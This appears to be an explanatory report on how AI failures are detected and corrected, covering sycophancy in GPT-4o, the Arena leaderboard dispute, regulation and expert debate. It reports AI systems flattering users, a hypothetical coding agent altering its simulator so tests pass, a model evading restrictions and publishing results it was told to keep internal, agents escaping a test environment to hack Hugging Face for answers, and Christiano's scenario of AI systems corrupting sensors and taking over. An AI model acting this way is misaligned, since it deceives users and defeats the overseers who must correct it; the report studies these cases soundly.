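The researchers also had a second language model remove harmful conversations before each round of training. This often helped, but the second model was better at recognizing open encouragement of harm than subtler behaviour. In the booking task, the filter stopped the chatbot from falsely claiming success, but the chatbot learned to talk people out of booking instead, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. Some managers similarly switched from optimistic accounting to cutting research after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. If correctors remove only the failures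 they notice, the ones that remain may be mostly hidden.

These users were simulated too. Cheng and colleagues in 2025 and Sharma and colleagues in 2026 later studied real people, but they examined what people reward, not what several rounds of training on their ratings would do. OpenAI provided a partial test in 2025 when it released an update to GPT-4o trained partly on users' ratings, then withdrew it for being too flattering.

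### Whether correction can keep up with more capable systems

The models in these experiments could do little damage between one round and the next. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) consider much more capable systems whose objectives reward outcomes regardless of how the systems achieve them. They prove that, under their assumptions, a fixed objective of this kind leads a sufficiently capable system to catastrophe unless the designer supplies an impractically large amount of information.

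The amount of information needed is roughly what it takes to identify one safe outcome, multiplied by the number of safe outcomes the system needs to know about. That number may be in the millions or billions, because any particular outcome will probably be unattainable. A catastrophe here means a result much worse than an untrained system would achieve by acting at random. An untrained system is useless but mostly harmless, since doing great damage takes competence.

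One of their examples is a coding agent that maintains the software for an electricity grid. The agent is scored on the number of power cuts and on whether its code passes simulated safety tests. Most power cuts are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety limits that trigger them. It then changes the simulator so that the code still passes the tests. Anyone who noticed could forbid both actions, but there are too many possible failures to forbid them all in advance. The agent has also captured the feedback that would have revealed the problem, so its operators might learn of it only from a large blackout.

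The basic version of the proof assumes that learning one outcome is good gives the system no information about any other. This is a strong simplification, since real models routinely generalize from examples. Marklund and colleagues extend the result to groups of equally good outcomes and argue that generalization is unlikely to solve the problem, but they leave a fuller treatment to later work. The theorem is therefore better evidence that a fixed objective becomes risky as capability grows than of how capable a system would have to be for that to happen.

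Marklund and colleagues suggest two remedies. Developers can limit how hard a system optimizes. The researchers prove that a suitable limit can make even a poor objective useful, though it also restricts what the system can achieve. Developers can also keep updating the objective as they watch the system work. The researchers consider this promising but leave open when it would prevent a catastrophe. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's guarantee does not answer that question, because it applies only to a system that changes the world slowly enough for people to respond.

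## Corrections of deployed AI systems, 2025 to 2026

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT flatter its users, and began withdrawing it four days later. This was an example of feedback capture in a product used by hundreds of millions of people, and OpenAI reacted far faster than anyone did in auditing, credit rating or aviation. But the earlier version it restored was also sycophantic, and some users later campaigned to keep that model.

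### From release to rollback

The update changed GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), engineers test many small changes to a model's training separately and then combine them into one candidate. The training rewards answers for qualities such as being correct, helpful and safe. For this update, OpenAI added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users.

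The candidate did well on OpenAI's automated tests. OpenAI also gave it to a small number of users, who seemed to like it, and compared their reactions with those of people using the existing version. In the New York Times investigation *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) report that users given the candidate were also more likely to come back each day. Experienced staff talked with the model in what the company calls a "vibe check", and some felt its behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI's release checks did not include a test for sycophancy, although its competitor Anthropic had developed one in 2022.

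Accounts differ on how clear the staff's warning was. OpenAI says its testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy and that some were more worried about tone and style. Employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team in charge of ChatGPT's tone had found the model too eager to validate users and had set up a channel on the company's messaging system to discuss this. In both accounts, OpenAI released the update because users liked it, a decision it later called wrong.

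- **Thursday, April 24:** OpenAI began the release.
- **Friday, April 25:** The release was complete. Sam Altman, the chief executive, announced that the update had improved the model's intelligence and personality.
- **Saturday and Sunday, April 26 and 27:** Users complained in public that ChatGPT was praising everything. One asked, as a joke, whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT saw potential in it. Late on Sunday OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery.
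- **Monday, April 28:** OpenAI began to restore an earlier version, which took about 24 hours.
- **Friday, May 2:** OpenAI published its detailed account.

### Why the ratings hid the problem

In this case of feedback capture, OpenAI trained the model on users' ratings, then relied on users' ratings, preferences and usage to judge whether the training had worked. A model that had learned to please its raters would pass that check whether or not it had become more useful, and testing it on more users would only have strengthened the case for releasing it.

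OpenAI's early assessment was that the new reward and several other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It did not say how much each change contributed. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

The expert testers were outside the captured channel because they judged the model partly against OpenAI's written principles for its behaviour. They saw that something was wrong but could not stop the release. People on social media were outside the channel too, even though they were also users. People who compare screenshots or ask about a deliberately silly idea can see that ChatGPT calls everyone's ideas brilliant, which is hard to tell from its praise for one's own idea. Their complaints embarrassed OpenAI, which could restore the previous version in a day, but few failures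 are both so visible and so easy to fix.

### What the rollback left in place

The restored version dated from late March. OpenAI described it as more balanced, but Altman had written that "the last couple of" updates, which included the March one, had made ChatGPT too sycophantic. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI did not want to go back further because it would lose the March version's gains in mathematics, science and coding.

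An earlier warning came in March, when Altman and other executives received puzzling emails from people who said ChatGPT understood them as nobody ever had and was revealing the mysteries of the universe. Altman asked colleagues to look into it. At the time, OpenAI searched conversations for fraud and foreign influence campaigns, but not for signs of self-harm or psychological distress.

The *Times* found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine were hospitalized and three died. These reports cannot show how many of the crises would have happened without ChatGPT. One of the dead was Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California who had discussed suicide with ChatGPT. He died on April 11, two weeks before the update, so an instant rollback would not have saved him, even if ChatGPT contributed to his death.

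After releasing its next main model, GPT-5, in August, OpenAI estimated from a sample of conversations that 0.07 percent of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. That is about 560,000 people out of 800 million weekly users. The figure does not show whether ChatGPT caused their symptoms, but a test that relies on averages could easily miss harm to such a small share of users. A trial with 10,000 typical users would include about seven such people. If the model being tested harmed all seven, the average rating would barely move even if they all disliked it, and some of them might well prefer it.

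### Whether OpenAI kept its promises

OpenAI made a long list of promises in its two statements. Some are easy to check, while others concern decisions inside the company.

| Promise | What followed |
|---|---|
| Test for sycophancy before release | Kept for GPT-5 in August 2025, with published results |
| Broaden the tests of behaviour | Tests for emotional reliance added in October 2025 |
| Let bad behaviour block a release even if users like the model | Hard to check, since outsiders rarely hear of a blocked release |
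| Give expert testers' impressions more weight | Hard to check for the same reason |
| Give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction | Hard to check without knowing the training rewards |
| Let volunteers try some models early | Promised only "in some cases", so hard to break |
| Announce even small updates and their known limitations | Some later changes announced, with at least partial test results |
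| Offer a choice of personalities | Kept |

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), a report on the model's safety tests, provides the best evidence of improvement. OpenAI scored answers to a fixed set of realistic conversations, with lower scores meaning less sycophancy. The latest GPT-4o scored 0.145, the standard GPT-5 model 0.052, and the version that reasons at length before answering 0.040. In early tests with real users, sycophantic answers were 69 percent less common for free users and 75 percent for paying users.

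OpenAI had also used a sycophancy score as a reward in training, which made the measure a target. *GPT-5s Are Alive*, a commentary on the release, calls the reduction a large improvement but warns that in the long run such training may teach a model to flatter people in ways they don't notice. The simulated booking chatbot that switched from lying to discouraging users from booking shows how this could happen. If OpenAI's grader misses subtle flattery, the results from both fixed tests and real conversations could look better than they should.

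Outsiders also found improvements. Psychiatrists at Stanford and the nonprofit Common Sense Media compared GPT-5 with GPT-4o and found it better at detecting mental health problems, although it still missed harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation. A laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology found that GPT-5 handled simulated crises much better but still had trouble with users who felt addicted to chatbots. In October OpenAI updated the model again with advice from more than 170 mental health experts. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* reports a 65 to 80 percent reduction in answers that fell short of the company's standards.

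### The lawsuits

Raine's parents sued OpenAI in August 2025. The company then acknowledged that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations. By February 2026 there were a dozen similar cases in California, and the San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026) brought them together. In the petition, lawyers alleged that OpenAI had designed ChatGPT to foster psychological dependency, partly through "heightened sycophancy" that affirmed users' emotions. Five of the eight cases in the petition concern the deaths of people aged 16 to 48, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026).

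The number of suits has kept growing. In July, lawyers told the court that it could soon rise from about two dozen to 50 or more (Swift, 2026, *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*). Florida sued OpenAI in June, and eight more states sued on October 14. These eight states mainly accuse the company of claiming without good grounds that ChatGPT was safe (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). They also cite ChatGPT's sycophancy as evidence that OpenAI was manipulating users to keep them engaged and dependent.

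These are allegations. OpenAI has admitted that it released a sycophantic update, that users' ratings probably contributed to the problem, and that its safeguards can weaken in long conversations. It has not admitted causing anyone's death or setting out to make users dependent. The San Francisco order dealt only with how the cases should proceed. A federal judge has also refused to halt a related wrongful-death case, but Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* explains that the question was whether that case had to give way to the ones in state court. Neither ruling decided whether ChatGPT was defective or caused the harm.

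Courts could still help correct AI systems. They can make OpenAI hand over internal documents, and they do not depend on its users' approval. But they are slow. The San Francisco cases may take years, and OpenAI has already replaced the model that most of the early cases concern.

### The users who wanted GPT-4o back

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it released GPT-5 in August 2025. Many users found the new model cold, and some felt they had lost a friend. After users protested, OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers, as The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) recounts. It also made GPT-5 warmer by having it say things like "Good question". Futurism's *Leave 4o Alone* quotes OpenAI as saying that internal tests showed no rise in sycophancy, but notes that the company did not explain how such praise differs from sycophancy.

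The company had commercial reasons to listen. In October Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told staff that OpenAI faced its greatest competitive pressure yet and that the safer model was not connecting with users, according to four employees who spoke to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. An accompanying memo set a year-end goal of 5 percent more daily users. OpenAI says that it wants "healthy engagement" and that people return to ChatGPT because it is useful.

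On January 29, 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT on February 13. It said that only 0.1 percent of users still chose the model each day, which probably understates demand because users without a subscription had lost access to the model. OpenAI also said that feedback from people who preferred GPT-4o had "directly shaped" GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which offered more warmth and more control over personality. The preferences that had helped make GPT-4o sycophantic therefore also influenced its successors, though this time OpenAI was testing for sycophancy.

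Campaigners organized as #keep4o called GPT-4o's retirement a "calculated breach of trust" in their *#keep4o Community Press Release* (2026) and accused OpenAI of breaking promises about how long the model would remain. Other users tried to build their own versions, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) describes in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*. *On the impact of removal, the failure of replacements*, the campaigners' own analysis of posts, found that the most common reason for keeping the model was a "trusted relationship" (36 percent of posts). Another 18 percent mentioned replacements that had not worked. People who post for a campaign are hardly typical users, but these figures suggest that many had become attached to the model itself.

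After Enron and the financial crisis, companies lobbied to loosen the reforms while the public lost interest. With GPT-4o, some of the people the correction was meant to protect opposed it. They may have been right about their own interests, since some used the model for creative work, and an adult can reasonably prefer a warm chatbot to a cold one. But OpenAI cannot tell from a thumbs-up whether a user received welcome warmth or harmful flattery. OpenAI still retired GPT-4o, but left it available to software developers.

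### Private tests on a public ranking

Users' votes can also mislead people who are choosing between models. On Chatbot Arena, a website now called Arena, a visitor asks a question, reads answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. The site turns the votes into scores with the same kind of formula that reward models use. Developers, investors and journalists follow the resulting ranking closely.

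Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, examined about two million of these contests, involving 243 models. They found that Meta had privately tested 27 variants before releasing its Llama 4 models, and that Google had tested ten in early 2025. A developer could test many variants and make only the highest-scoring one public.

Luck inflates a score chosen this way, as it did in Dave and colleagues' simulated market. The researchers submitted two identical copies of a model and got scores of 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. LMArena, the operator, objected in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the margins of error overlapped, so the gap was ordinary noise. That is correct, but a developer that can pick its best result benefits from the noise.

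How much it benefits is harder to say. The margins were about 20 points either way, which suggests a standard error of about 10. The best of 27 equally good variants would on average score two standard errors above its true level:

expected inflation ≈ 2 × 10 = 20 points

The paper also gives larger estimates from a simulation, but they are inconsistent. One passage gives a gain of about 100 points from ten variants, and another gives about 50 from twenty. LMArena objected that these numbers depended on a spread the researchers had chosen. It estimated a gain of 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes, shrinking towards zero as new visitors vote on the released model. The inflation from luck was therefore probably modest and temporary, though large enough to move a model several places.

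New votes do not correct for model variants that suit voters' tastes without being more useful. Singh and colleagues trained a model on increasing amounts of Arena data, and its win rate on a related test called ArenaHard rose from 23.5 to 49.9 percent, with little benefit on other tasks. LMArena replied that ArenaHard has only 500 questions and uses an AI judge, so the result does not show what would happen on a ranking based on human votes. The experiment is a reasonable warning about Goodhart divergence, but it did not measure that divergence directly on Arena.

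The two sides also argued over access to the data. LMArena said the paper undercounted open models and that their share was 40.9 percent, not 8.8. The lower figure covers only models whose developers release everything. Adding those whose developers release only the trained model brings the paper's own total to 38.6 percent, so the two sides differ mostly in how they define "open."

Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, a developer that competes on the ranking. In 2024 they had noticed that one of their models appeared in surprisingly few contests, and they learned about the private testing when they asked why. Cohere's interest in criticizing the ranking also gave its staff a reason to investigate. LMArena denied favouring anyone, saying that its policy on testing unreleased models had been public since March 2024 and that every developer could submit several variants.

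The researchers had made five recommendations. By April 2026, according to Arena's policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, the site had clearly adopted one of them, a public list of retired models. It had not adopted the two strictest, which were to publish every private score and to limit how many variants a developer may test at once. Developers still get those scores privately. The policy also does not require Arena to retire open and closed models at equal rates. Arena can still show new and leading models more often, though it says it adjusts the scores for this.

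Arena went further than it had first promised in labeling scores. In 2025 it planned to label a score provisional only if the developer had tested more than ten variants in parallel. Now it labels the score of any model tested anonymously before release as preliminary until enough new votes arrive. A developer that shows an unreleased model on the ranking must also confirm in writing that it will release the identical model. In April 2025, Meta caused a controversy by ranking highly with a version of Llama 4 that differed from the one it released.

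### OpenAI's pause in 2026

The case of the internal model that OpenAI paused in 2026 differed because users' ratings played no part in it. The model could work alone for very long periods and was more persistent than its predecessors. In OpenAI's account, published on July 20, it sometimes got around restrictions to finish a task, and once published results outside the company after being told to keep them internal. Checks of individual actions could miss this, because each step might seem acceptable even when the whole sequence was not.

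OpenAI built new tests from the incidents and trained the model to remember its instructions during long tasks. It also added a monitor that follows the work from start to finish and can pause it until a person has reviewed it. To test the monitor, staff recreated some of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be minor.

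This evidence is promising but limited. OpenAI replayed only a small set of cases and graded the results itself. It had seen no serious evasion of the safeguards since restoring access, but only several weeks had passed. Tests built from known failures also reveal more about those failures than about new ones. OpenAI made a similar point about a later model when it revised its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) in September. It added that not observing failures does not establish that a model is reliable across settings, partly because models may recognize that they are being tested.

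### How the corrections compare

The April update and GPT-4o's longer-standing sycophancy need separate rows, because OpenAI corrected them at very different speeds.

| Case | Time to detection | Who noticed | Harm | Durability of the repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 update to GPT-4o | Two days after full release | Expert testers before release, then users in public | Flattery and some bad advice on a huge scale for a few days | Update withdrawn for good, but demand for a warmer model returned |
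| GPT-4o's longer-standing sycophancy | First signs in March 2025, scale unclear for months | Users who wrote in, families and journalists | Mental health crises and deaths, with ChatGPT's role disputed | Less sycophancy in GPT-5; GPT-4o left ChatGPT in February 2026 |
| Private testing on Arena | At least eight months | A competing developer | Misleading rankings | Disclosure rules still in force in April 2026, as was private testing |
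| OpenAI's long-running model | Not disclosed | Staff monitoring its use | Apparently minor, though outsiders had already used the published results | No serious repeat in the first several weeks |

The most serious alleged harm took much longer to recognize than ChatGPT's silly praise in April 2025. Anyone could get ChatGPT to praise a bad business idea and post the answer, and the praise became a public joke. The crises developed in private, often among people who valued the conversations. Average ratings were a poor guide to both problems.

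Authority also mattered. OpenAI's expert testers noticed the problem before release but could not block the update, while the staff monitoring the long-running model were part of an effort that could pause it. Pausing that model was also easier because it had no paying customers to object. Arena's critics had no authority and had to rely on publicity, which got them more disclosure but no limit on private testing.

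No regulator started any of these repairs, and only the harm to GPT-4o's users resembles the disasters that led to reform in other industries. This supports the hope that people can correct AI systems early, but the sample is biased towards successful repairs because OpenAI disclosed how it had handled the April update and the long-running model, and a company has less reason to publicize a failure it has not fixed.

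## Whether an AI failure would bring the same kind of reform

Enron's bankruptcy, the mortgage defaults and the MAX crashes led to reform because outsiders could see the damage, trace it to a cause and change the rules afterwards. Researchers disagree about whether AI failures would allow the same, partly because they expect different things of advanced AI. Historical cases can't settle which expectations are right, but the AI incidents of 2025 and 2026 provide some early evidence.

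### Failing at small tasks first

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, expect AI to spread through the economy gradually, as earlier technologies did. They argue in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that dangerous flaws will therefore show up while the stakes are low. An organization will not let a system make important decisions until it has proved reliable on lesser ones. If a robot told to get paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible ignored traffic laws or stole the paperclips, people would shut it down and redesign it long before they put anything similar in charge of a factory.

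They also expect regulation to work on companies that cut corners. Garment factories, meatpackers, steamboat operators, mines and early aviation companies all neglected safety because other people bore much of the cost of accidents. Once regulation made the companies bear it, they stopped competing by cutting safety. Among developers of self-driving cars, the cautious Waymo pulled ahead, while Cruise lost its licence and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. These are too few companies to show that caution caused success, but Cruise's case shows that a regulator that can revoke licences can penalise carelessness.

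In transport, it is usually fairly clear when a product has caused harm. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that social media is different, since researchers still dispute how much damage recommendation algorithms do and regulators have been slow to act. They expect some uses of AI to resemble transport and others to resemble social media. GPT-4o resembled both, because its flattery was public but its users' crises were private. Existing databases of AI incidents are not much help with private harms because they rely on news reports.

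The argument also depends on a system behaving in important work as it did in trials. A system might instead behave well during testing and cause harm once it has more power, which is known as deceptive alignment. Narayanan and Kapoor regard this as an engineering problem. They argue that developers can examine a model's internal workings, that other AI systems can help detect deception, and that ordinary financial and safety controls do not depend on the model's honesty. The point about controls is persuasive as long as people keep them. The point about internal workings is less persuasive at present, because when Wen and colleagues searched a model's internal activity for signs of error, they did little better than guessing.

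### How correction can leave hidden failures behind

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher who helped develop RLHF, doubts that the worst failures would be visible. *What failure looks like*, which he published in 2019, begins by distinguishing goals that people can measure quickly from goals that they can't. A campaign can learn by trial and error how to persuade Bob to vote for Alice, but trial and error is much less useful for helping Bob work out whether voting for Alice would bring about the kind of society he wants. Police can also measure a fall in reported crime more easily than a fall in actual crime.

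Machine learning makes people much better at pursuing measurable goals. Christiano expects people to notice when a proxy goes wrong and improve it, and for a while he expects this to work. In his account, the world eventually becomes too complicated for people to improve the proxies by thinking about them, so they also have to find improvements by trial and error, which relies on another measurable goal. There may never be a moment when most people agree that something has gone wrong, partly because many of them really will be getting richer.

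Two years later Christiano described this in more detail in *Another (outer) alignment failure story*. In the story, AI systems run factories, manage investments and plan defence, and their early failures are obvious. An investment adviser puts its client's money into a Ponzi scheme. A factory colludes with its auditors to report excellent results despite having no revenue. In a war game, drones let the enemy take a city, then corrupt the communications so that everything there seems fine.

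People sensibly penalize the adviser when a fraud comes to light, train the factory on corrected audit figures and check on the city by satellite. They also audit the auditors and install more cameras. These fixes teach the AI systems to avoid anything that people would eventually discover, which is nearly the same as avoiding harm as long as people understand the factories. But more and more factories make parts for other automated factories, and AI systems start to build and maintain the cameras. The AI watchdogs that people train to be sceptical always report a danger they cannot explain, and the others never report one, so people learn nothing from either. Eventually the AI systems take over the sensors and the data centres, while every report still looks perfect.

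An example shows why a falling number of reported failures is weak evidence. Suppose a system has 80 faults that people would notice and 20 that they would not. Each round of correction removes half of the visible faults and, by luck, 5 percent of the hidden ones. After four rounds the system is much better, but about three quarters of its remaining faults are hidden. Now suppose instead that training turns a quarter of the corrected faults into hidden ones, much as happened with the simulated booking chatbot.

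| | Visible faults | Hidden faults |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 80 | 20 |
| After four rounds, if correction only removes faults | 5 | 16 |
| After four rounds, if a quarter of corrected faults become hidden | 5 | 33 |

The number of reported faults falls by the same amount in both cases, but in the second there are more hidden faults than at the start. Distinguishing the two would require a check that does not depend on what people happen to notice, such as the engineers' repeat measurements in Gujarat.

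In Christiano's story, which he does not offer as a forecast, AI is somewhat harder to align and the outcome is worse than he expects, but society also handles AI more competently. A slower transition would make the story much less frightening by giving people more time to solve the problem with AI's help. The story is therefore better evidence that competent correction could fail than that it will.

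The 2019 essay raises a problem for the optimistic argument, which relies on both good correction and warning shots. If people are good at correcting small failures, they may never see a medium-sized one that would make them take the larger danger seriously. Small failures are still worth correcting, and AI developers could pool reports of the ones they fix, as airlines do with near misses.

### A failure with no second attempt

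Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants to halt the development of more powerful AI, think the decisive failure will be obvious and that people will not survive it. In *Will there be warning shots?*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that a superintelligence, an AI that far surpasses people at almost everything, would not act so clumsily that people could stop it at the last moment. Any disaster that people survive would therefore come from a much weaker system, and people might learn the wrong lesson from it. If a terrorist used AI to start a pandemic, for example, AI companies could say that the world urgently needed better AI to defend against pandemics.

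Yudkowsky and Soares also doubt that developers could learn enough from a weaker system's failure. When a fire killed the three astronauts of Apollo 1 in 1967, NASA's engineers understood the spacecraft well enough to trace the probable cause to worn wiring near a leaky coolant line. Six of the seven missions that later tried to land on the moon succeeded. AI developers train a model instead of designing its parts, and when it misbehaves they mostly retrain it until the behaviour becomes rare. In August 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares gave the example of sycophancy, which was still a problem months after it had become notorious.

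They contrast this with the thorough investigations that follow air crashes, but the MAX case weakens that contrast. Within weeks of the first crash, the FAA knew enough to estimate how many more there would be, and it let the aircraft keep flying. Even when engineers understand a failure well enough to repair it, someone still has to make them repair it in time.

*Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), Christiano's reply to Yudkowsky, agrees that developers have to get alignment right on the first attempt that really matters. But Christiano thinks they can learn a great deal before then. Researchers can build small models that show the expected failures and test remedies on them. Weaker systems will probably reveal their abilities, because developers train AI to do impressive things, which discourages systems from hiding what they can do. AI may also speed up alignment research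 well before it becomes catastrophically dangerous.

Yudkowsky argued that a capable system might deliberately look safe, which would keep people from noticing its other problems. Christiano answers that researchers can study this kind of deception in advance. He argues that the other problems hardly matter unless researchers solve this one, and that solving it would let them go on to study the rest. Neither has shown how well lessons from weak systems carry over to much stronger ones, and most of the disagreement depends on that.

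Airlines won't keep buying Boeing aircraft that crash, but Christiano concedes that developers can probably sell valuable AI products without having solved alignment, so commercial failure may not force them to solve it until it is too late. He thinks this makes the problem much harder for institutions, though not for scientists. Governments and companies would have to act on laboratory results and careful argument. The SEC tried to act on an argument in 2000, before Enron collapsed, and mostly failed.

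Narayanan and Kapoor reject the premise. They call catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk, by which they mean that further research might show the true risk to be zero. They also expect people to keep control of important decisions, so a misaligned system would face many other safeguards.

An incident in July 2026 gives each side some support. Agents built on two OpenAI models escaped a closed test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, apparently to get the answers to the test. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) calls it the first known autonomous cyber incident involving systems that were not yet public. As Narayanan and Kapoor would predict, the flaw appeared during testing and did limited damage, and OpenAI acknowledged it within days of Hugging Face's announcement. But OpenAI had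 not yet released the more powerful model to the public, and it still helped harm an outside company, which shows that testing a system on small tasks first is a safeguard only if the system cannot get out of the test.

### What turns an event into a warning

People also have to agree that an event was a warning. The pseudonymous writer Gwern argues in *What Is an 'AI Warning Shot'?* (2024) that a warning shot "is a conclusion, not a fact or observation." Gwern's example is Sydney, a persona of Microsoft's Bing chatbot that became notorious in 2023 for threatening users. Some people saw an early sign of danger. Others saw a minor bug that Microsoft could patch, and many thought it was funny, because Sydney obviously could not carry out its threats. An incompetent system's attempts at manipulation will often look harmless in this way. If Sydney had carried out its threats, people would have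 called the result a disaster rather than a warning.

The rule for updating a belief makes this more precise:

odds after the event = odds before × (chance of the event if AI is dangerous ÷ chance of it if AI is safe)

Two people can see the same events, reason correctly, and still disagree about whether AI is dangerous. Suppose each starts out thinking there is a 10 percent chance that it is, or odds of 1 to 9. One thinks a chatbot is five times as likely to threaten someone if AI is dangerous as if it isn't. After one such threat, her odds become 5 to 9, or about 36 percent, and a second takes her to about 74 percent. The other thinks a harmless bug would produce the same threats just as often, so he stays at 10 percent however many chatbots threaten people.

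Near misses can even reassure people. Gwern points out that some people take the nuclear near misses of the Cold War as evidence that the danger was never great, since no war followed. In factories and cockpits, people often get used to small faults that do no harm until several occur together, a pattern called the normalization of deviance. After an accident, investigators usually find a long list of such faults.

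Real disasters can fail to persuade people too. Before COVID, biosecurity experts had warned about laboratory accidents, and particularly about research that makes viruses more dangerous. Researchers still argue over whether such an accident started the pandemic. Yudkowsky and Soares think even a small chance that one did should have stopped the riskiest research, but in August 2025 that work was continuing in most of the world, and the issue had become more political.

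To produce useful limits on AI, an event would probably have to come early enough, surprise people, clearly involve AI, and make them want more caution instead of more AI. Somebody would also need a workable proposal ready. After an AI-assisted pandemic, investigators might never establish AI's part, and governments might want AI to help develop vaccines. AI's part in an attack on a power grid might be easier to prove, but people have expected such attacks for years, and the obvious response would be to buy AI for defence. WorldCom's fraud came close to meeting the equivalent conditions. It was sudden and enormous, it plainly involved a failed audit, and a suitable bill was already before the Senate.

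A proposal prepared in advance can be adopted after an event it does not fit. After the September 11 attacks, the United States overthrew the government of Iraq, which had little to do with the attacks. Yudkowsky and Soares explain that some officials already wanted to do this and used the attacks as an opportunity. They hope that people who want to ban superintelligence will be equally prepared if a lesser AI causes a disaster. Romano's criticism of laws made in a crisis would apply here too.

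### Whether the law can keep up

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act about eight months after Enron's bankruptcy, a new certification law 21 months after the second MAX crash, and Dodd-Frank three years after the mass mortgage downgrades. OpenAI replaced GPT-4o as its main model less than four months after the sycophantic update. If METR's central estimate for Anthropic is right, 21 months now brings about as much progress as 42 months did before. A law written in response to one model's failure would probably take effect several models later. Theory suggests that this delay matters a lot, because the proof that updating a proxy works requires the system to change the world slowly between updates.

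Narayanan and Kapoor reasonably reply that new abilities affect most people only when organizations adopt them, which happens slowly. This gives regulators more time than the pace of new releases suggests. But they note in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026) that attackers don't have to wait for organizations to adopt new abilities. The Hugging Face incident suggests the same is true of a developer's own tests.

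They prefer a policy of resilience, which means preparing for harm in advance so that it does less damage. It includes early warning systems, mandatory reports of adverse events, and legal protection for whistleblowers and outside researchers. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, their later clarification, says that policymakers will have to react nimbly to effects nobody can foresee. Much of this would build a sound feedback channel before a scandal, and it would help even if Yudkowsky and Soares are right.

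Kapoor and Narayanan are much more reluctant than Yudkowsky and Soares to restrict what companies may release in order to prevent harms that have not yet happened. The US government once restricted exports of encryption software and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some. It feared criminals would use encryption to hide from the police. Courts and later administrations undid the restrictions, and online banking now depends on encryption. The example shows that acting early can be a mistake, but also that governments can reverse it. Yudkowsky and Soares want restrictions because they think people could not recover if governments acted too late.

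Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that resilience has its own difficulty. By May 2026 they had seen no concrete federal action on transparency, auditing or protection for safety researchers, although both camps support these measures. They blame a government in which too many people can block a decision. If even agreed measures cannot pass without a crisis, the pessimist's claim that only damage gives outsiders enough reason to act looks fairly strong, at least for the US Congress.

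Some American states and the European Union have done better, requiring incident reporting without waiting for an AI catastrophe on the scale of the MAX crashes. According to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), only China and the EU required incident reporting for general-purpose AI by July 2025. A year later, California, New York and Illinois also had such laws.

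### How governments responded to the incidents of 2025 and 2026

The state laws were a poor fit for the Hugging Face incident. They list four kinds of reportable event, and three require actual harm, which at the upper end means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if this shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Arnold and Llerena conclude that OpenAI may not have had to report the incident. They object that these laws require someone to know whether an event was deceptive or dangerous before reporting it, when a report is supposed to help people find that out. Even a mandatory report needs little more than a date and a short summary. Most of what the public knows about the break-in comes from OpenAI's voluntary account.

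In the EU, developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay", as act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* explains. This still relies on developers to recognize and describe their own incidents. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (2026) warns that similar incidents could go unreported unless regulators interpret the duty with its purpose in mind.

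Governments have nevertheless reacted to incidents that did fairly little direct damage, which suggests they would not wait for a catastrophe to act. Some reactions give an independent corrector a lasting role, as the Sarbanes-Oxley Act did by creating the PCAOB, while others only address a particular harm.

In October 2026 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) confirmed that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic over possible violations of consumer protection law, as CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. It reportedly asked for documents on safety incidents and safeguards, and later demanded testimony from executives. While the investigation lasts, an outsider can demand evidence that the companies would not otherwise publish. But the FTC is using an old power to examine unfair or deceptive practices, and the investigation does not give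 anyone new the job of judging the next model.

A settlement could change that by requiring regular outside assessments, though the precedent is discouraging. A 2012 FTC settlement required Facebook to hire an independent assessor of its privacy controls. The assessor, PricewaterhouseCoopers, found the controls effective over a period in which Facebook learned that Cambridge Analytica had obtained its users' data. Facebook had chosen and paid the assessor, much as Enron paid Andersen.

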